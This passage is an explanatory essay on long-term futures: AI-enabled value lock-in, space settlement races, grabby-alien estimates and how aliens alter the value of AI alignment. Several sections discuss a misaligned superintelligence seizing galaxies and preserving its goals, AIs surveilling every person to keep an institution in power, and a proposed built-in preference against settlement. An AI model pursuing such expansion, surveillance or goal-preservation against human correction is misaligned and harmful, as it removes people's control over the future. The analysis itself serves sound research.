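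Written rules preserve meaning badly, because nobody can ask a dead author how a rule applies to a new technology. An institution with advanced AI could store a mind that had studied the constitution and run it whenever a hard case arose. Digital storage would keep that mind intact. Suppose each copy of a bit, a single 0 or 1, has an independent 1% chance of going wrong in a century, and a machine restores the majority version at the end of every century. The bit is then lost only if most of its copies go wrong in the same century.

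| Number of copies | Chance per century that most copies are wrong | Chance of at least one such failure in a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Practically certain |
| 3 | 0.03% | Practically certain |
| 11 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.4% |
| 21 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A mind contains a vast number of bits, so it would need more copies or a more efficient error-correcting code, but a modest increase in storage reduces errors enormously. Keeping copies in many places, and later around several stars, would also protect against local disasters.

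Even if an AI is stored perfectly, a running copy can change as it learns. An AI that runs a civilization has to learn new facts, and its goals may be connected to the rest of its thinking, as human goals seem to be, so learning could change them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original version for every important decision. Several copies could hear the evidence in different orders and then vote, and copies that had learned little could supervise those that had learned a lot. A very cautious institution could forbid the questions that tended to change its AIs' minds, but this would end progress in philosophy.

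A mutiny or general strike would achieve nothing, because loyal machines would do the work of soldiers, police and engineers. The institution could also assign an AI to watch every person. The institution would need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping to unclaimed parts of space.

Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storage and rebels are solid, but they are less sure that the AIs would stay loyal. Leaving aliens aside, they consider it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They claim that lock-in is feasible but don't claim that anyone will choose it.

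They also assume that people can align AI at human level and do not discuss what would happen after a machine takeover. A misaligned superintelligence would also want to preserve its goals, but it would face its own alignment problem. If it did not know how to build a more capable system that shared its goals, it would have to stop improving itself or risk losing them. Its values might therefore be less stable at first than those of an AI whose makers understood how to set goals.

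### From ten years to a billion

A government could achieve permanent control in stages. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure itself for another 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40. If each term is twice as long as the last, 27 terms cover more than a billion years. If each term has a 99% chance of securing the next, the government has a 76% chance of lasting that long. With a 95% chance per term, its chance of lasting that long falls to 25%. A government that had to secure itself again every ten years, with the same 99% chance each time, would almost certainly be gone within five thousand years.

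MacAskill expects several of the usual causes of change to disappear. One is the death of rulers, since digital minds need not die, and a tyrant who could copy himself might fill the government and army with his copies. People who design their successors could give them preferences that make them loyal, so a dictatorship might not need to spy on anyone. Eventually few important technologies would be left to discover, so few inventions would upset the existing order.

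The evidence on ageing is weaker. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer, apparently because most dictators lose power in other ways. Immortality would therefore matter mainly in combination with loyal machines that prevented coups.

MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to events other than extinction or an AI takeover. On this estimate, early choices would matter greatly, but about two-thirds of the variance would remain in 2100. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this may be the most important century in history, and calls his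 main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### Whether the first to settle space keep it

Even without a world government, how people divide up space could have permanent effects. MacAskill suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever holds them first can keep them indefinitely. A "finders keepers" rule would favour whichever group was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. Owners might later trade or give away stars, but the first division would still shape the final one.

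An early start does not guarantee reaching the stars first. Suppose one group launches probes at half of light speed, and a rival launches at 80% of light speed a century later. Ignoring cosmic expansion, the rival arrives first at every star more than about 133 light years away. It could leave for Andromeda almost 1.9 million years after the first group and still arrive first. Nearly all the matter in the reachable universe is much further away than Andromeda, so a lead of a few decades matters little against faster probes. The lead would matter if both sides had already reached the highest practical speed, because a probe that left a year earlier would then arrive a year earlier everywhere.

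The leader could also use its head start to stop others from launching. In a Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss a much nearer-term version of this. They consider why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, whether the country could use this lead to "pull up the ladder" behind it, and how rivals might fight back. Blocking launches from one planet looks far easier than conquering millions of defended stars, so the contest for the galaxies might end before any probe leaves the solar system.

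### Drift, competition and staying open

Nobody on Earth could supervise a settlement in Andromeda, because news that its values had begun to change would take 2.5 million years to arrive. Finnveden and colleagues reply that every expedition could carry the same error-corrected values and a procedure for settling differences between settlements that later met. If values changed in 1% of galaxies anyway, and the others could defend themselves, the remaining 99% would keep the original values. The damage would be far greater if one deviant settlement could conquer its neighbours.

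Competition could change which values prevail even if no individual mind changed its own. Suppose settlers move ten light years at a time at half of light speed, so each journey takes 20 years. Settlers who build their next probes in 80 years advance ten light years per century, while those who spend another 25 years checking that the new probes share their values advance only eight. The faster group reaches nearly every new star first, so minds that care about speed come to occupy most of the frontier.

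This effect is strongest when settlement happens in many short steps. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, probes go directly from the solar system to each galaxy, so selection has little chance to act between galaxies, though it could still act within them. A single power that launched every probe could also make them all equally careful.

People might also choose to leave the future open. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could resist every cause of change except those it approved of, such as votes or moral reflection. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that short periods of reflection could be extended, much as a regime might extend its rule. This openness, like viatopia, would need some protection against force.

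An aligned superintelligence might well protect such a process, but one devoted to making titanium cubes would have no reason to. So if people deliberately avoid lock-in, a good future will be more flexible, but a bad one won't be much easier to escape.

Suppose the first superintelligence's values last with probability *q*, and are otherwise replaced by values that would have emerged whatever it wanted. The gain from alignment is then multiplied by *q*. If the gain would be 0.89 were its values certain to last, a *q* of 0.2 reduces it to about 0.18, which is still large for something that people might decide within a few years.

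### When humanity might meet others

Finnveden and colleagues consider alien civilizations the most likely threat to an otherwise permanent order. Nobody has seen any, but *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates where they might be. It uses a three-input model of "grabby" aliens, which expand steadily, visibly change the regions they control and prevent civilizations like ours from arising there.

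**The number of hard steps.** Advanced life may require several unlikely developments, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all within a time *T* is proportional to *Tⁿ*. On average, the steps and the time left over at the end divide the habitable period equally among them. Earth will be habitable for about 5.4 billion years in all, of which about 1.1 billion remain, so

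*5.4 ÷ (n + 1) ≈ 1.1*

and *n* is about 3.9. The time that life took to appear suggests a higher number, about 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a cautious middle value.

**The rate at which grabby civilizations appear.** If advanced life requires six hard steps, a planet that stayed habitable ten times as long as Earth would have a million times the chance of producing it. Most stars live longer than the Sun, some about 2,000 times as long, so humanity seems to have arrived surprisingly early. The proposed explanation is that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, leaving no empty space in which latecomers could evolve. Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity arrived at a typical time for such civilizations to begin, and use this assumption to estimate how often they appear.

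Alien civilizations that expanded slowly would occupy huge, visible patches of our sky. Very fast ones would usually arrive soon after their light did, so few observers would see them coming. Since astronomers see no such patches, Hanson and colleagues infer that grabby aliens, if they exist, expand at more than about a third of light speed.

They estimate from these inputs that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilization would end up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies, or between one in 200,000 and one in 670 of the 20 billion that Ord counts within reach of a light signal.

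Soares reaches a similar picture from rougher guesses. He expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light years away, and thinks how humanity builds AI will affect a sphere about 250 million light years in radius. That sphere contains about 70,000 galaxies, using Ord's figure for their density. Soares gives odds of 4 to 1 that aliens or their AI would eventually overpower a humanity without superintelligence, but these odds depend on humanity meeting aliens. He also guesses that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI, so some of humanity's neighbours might be AIs that outlived the species that built them. He credits many of these ideas to Hanson, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

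Humanity would lose more by waiting if other civilizations were also expanding. If two civilizations 500 million light years apart expanded at nearly light speed, they would meet halfway. Each year that humanity waited would move the border half a light year closer to Earth and remove about one part in 170 million of Soares's sphere. That is about thirty times the annual loss on Ord's figures, but a delay of a thousand years would still remove only 0.0006% of the sphere.

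### How far to trust the estimate

Critics have "forcefully challenged" the hard-steps assumption, which weakens the case for grabby aliens, according to Kipping (2026) in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*. Kipping therefore built a model without hard steps, using only the rate at which expanding civilizations appear, their speed and the earliest date they could begin.

He finds that it would have taken very few expanders to fill the universe. If expanders had started to appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, travelled at a tenth of light speed, and arisen in only one galaxy in a million, half of all galaxies would now be occupied. At nearly light speed, one in a billion would be enough. Since Earth is not inside an occupied region, expanders must either be extremely rare or have left some gaps.

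The observation does not settle which. Observers like us could only arise in unoccupied places, so we would find ourselves in one whether the universe was nearly empty or nearly full. Kipping gets a more definite answer by assuming that we are more likely to live in a universe that contains more observers. If *λ* is the rate at which expanders appear, the number of observers like us is proportional to

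*λ × exp(−kλ)*

where *k* is a constant. More expanders means more places where intelligence arises, but also less room for it. The number is greatest when about 63% of the universe is occupied. Philosophers dispute the assumption behind this result, and Kipping does not present it as a firm estimate.

Expansion might also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread without the bright signs of industry that astronomers look for. An empty-looking sky would then be weaker evidence against expansion. Hanson and colleagues also allow for this, and say that we could then infer nothing about the aliens' speed from not seeing them. Slower civilizations would each hold fewer galaxies, since halving a civilization's speed cuts the volume of its territory to one-eighth.

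Ord thinks humanity is more likely to be alone in the part of the universe it can affect, according to a comment quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*. MacAskill gives around a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos. Neither view is unreasonable, given how little evidence there is.

### If others would use the same stars

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* separates two claims. The "Civ-Saturation Hypothesis" is that spacefaring civilizations will take most resources whether or not one of them comes from Earth. The "Civ-Similarity Hypothesis" is that a civilization from Earth would use a given amount of matter about as well as the others would. If both are true, whether humanity expands matters much less than how well it behaves if it does.

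This weakens the usual case for preventing extinction. MacAskill thinks that if people died out but most other mammals survived, there would be a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilization on Earth. If that chance and the chance of alien settlement were both 50% and independent, our part of space would stay empty after human extinction in only a quarter of cases. If the replacements were as good as humanity, preventing extinction would then be worth 75% less than it first appears, a reduction MacAskill gives as an example.

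The effect on alignment is quite different, because a misaligned superintelligence may take the stars before anyone else can. The table is based on the assumptions that an aligned superintelligence would achieve 0.9 of the value of the best attainable future, that a misaligned one would create nothing of value, and that others would do as well as an aligned one.

| | Nobody else would come | 50% chance that others would | Others certain to come |
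|---|---|---|---|
| Value if a misaligned AI takes the stars | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value if a misaligned AI stays at home | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Gain from alignment if it takes the stars | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gain from alignment if it stays at home | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |

Other civilizations therefore reduce the gain only to the extent that a misaligned AI would leave them room. Most goals would give such an AI reasons to expand. If it had a 90% chance of expanding, the gain would be 0.855 if others had a 50% chance of arriving and 0.81 if they were certain to arrive. These values are shares of what Earth's civilization could achieve in its own region, so the absolute stakes would still shrink with the region, perhaps from billions of galaxies to tens of thousands.

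The assumption that others would do equally well is also doubtful. Tomasik suggests that humans may be unusually compassionate for an intelligent species, but humans are hardly neutral judges of this, and factory farming is evidence against it. Soares expects a future run by aliens to be better than an empty universe but orders of magnitude worse than even one run by humans without superintelligence. If others would achieve a hundredth of what an aligned superintelligence could, the gain from alignment would be at least 0.89 in every column.

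### Harm to others

A reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that a worthless but expansionist AI could do more harm than a nuclear war that ended humanity, because it would take galaxies that others might have used well. In the table's middle column, such an AI destroys an expected value of 0.45, and on Hanson's figures its territory might eventually include millions of galaxies. If it met an established civilization, the two might reach a bargain, but they might also fight or threaten whatever the other cared about most.

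*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* proposes a "Plan B" for AI safety, in which developers give early AI systems an active preference against settling space. If a system later proved trustworthy and willing to accept correction, people could remove the preference. If it turned out to be misaligned, it might still destroy humanity, but it would not settle other star systems.

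The proposal looks best to someone who expects there to be other civilizations with good values. If humanity is alone, confining a misaligned AI protects nobody and sacrifices whatever value the AI's own civilization might have had. The proposal would also be difficult to carry out, because the preference would have to survive in a system whose other values had gone wrong and withstand the usual reasons for gathering resources. Developers who could make a preference that durable would already have solved a considerable part of alignment.
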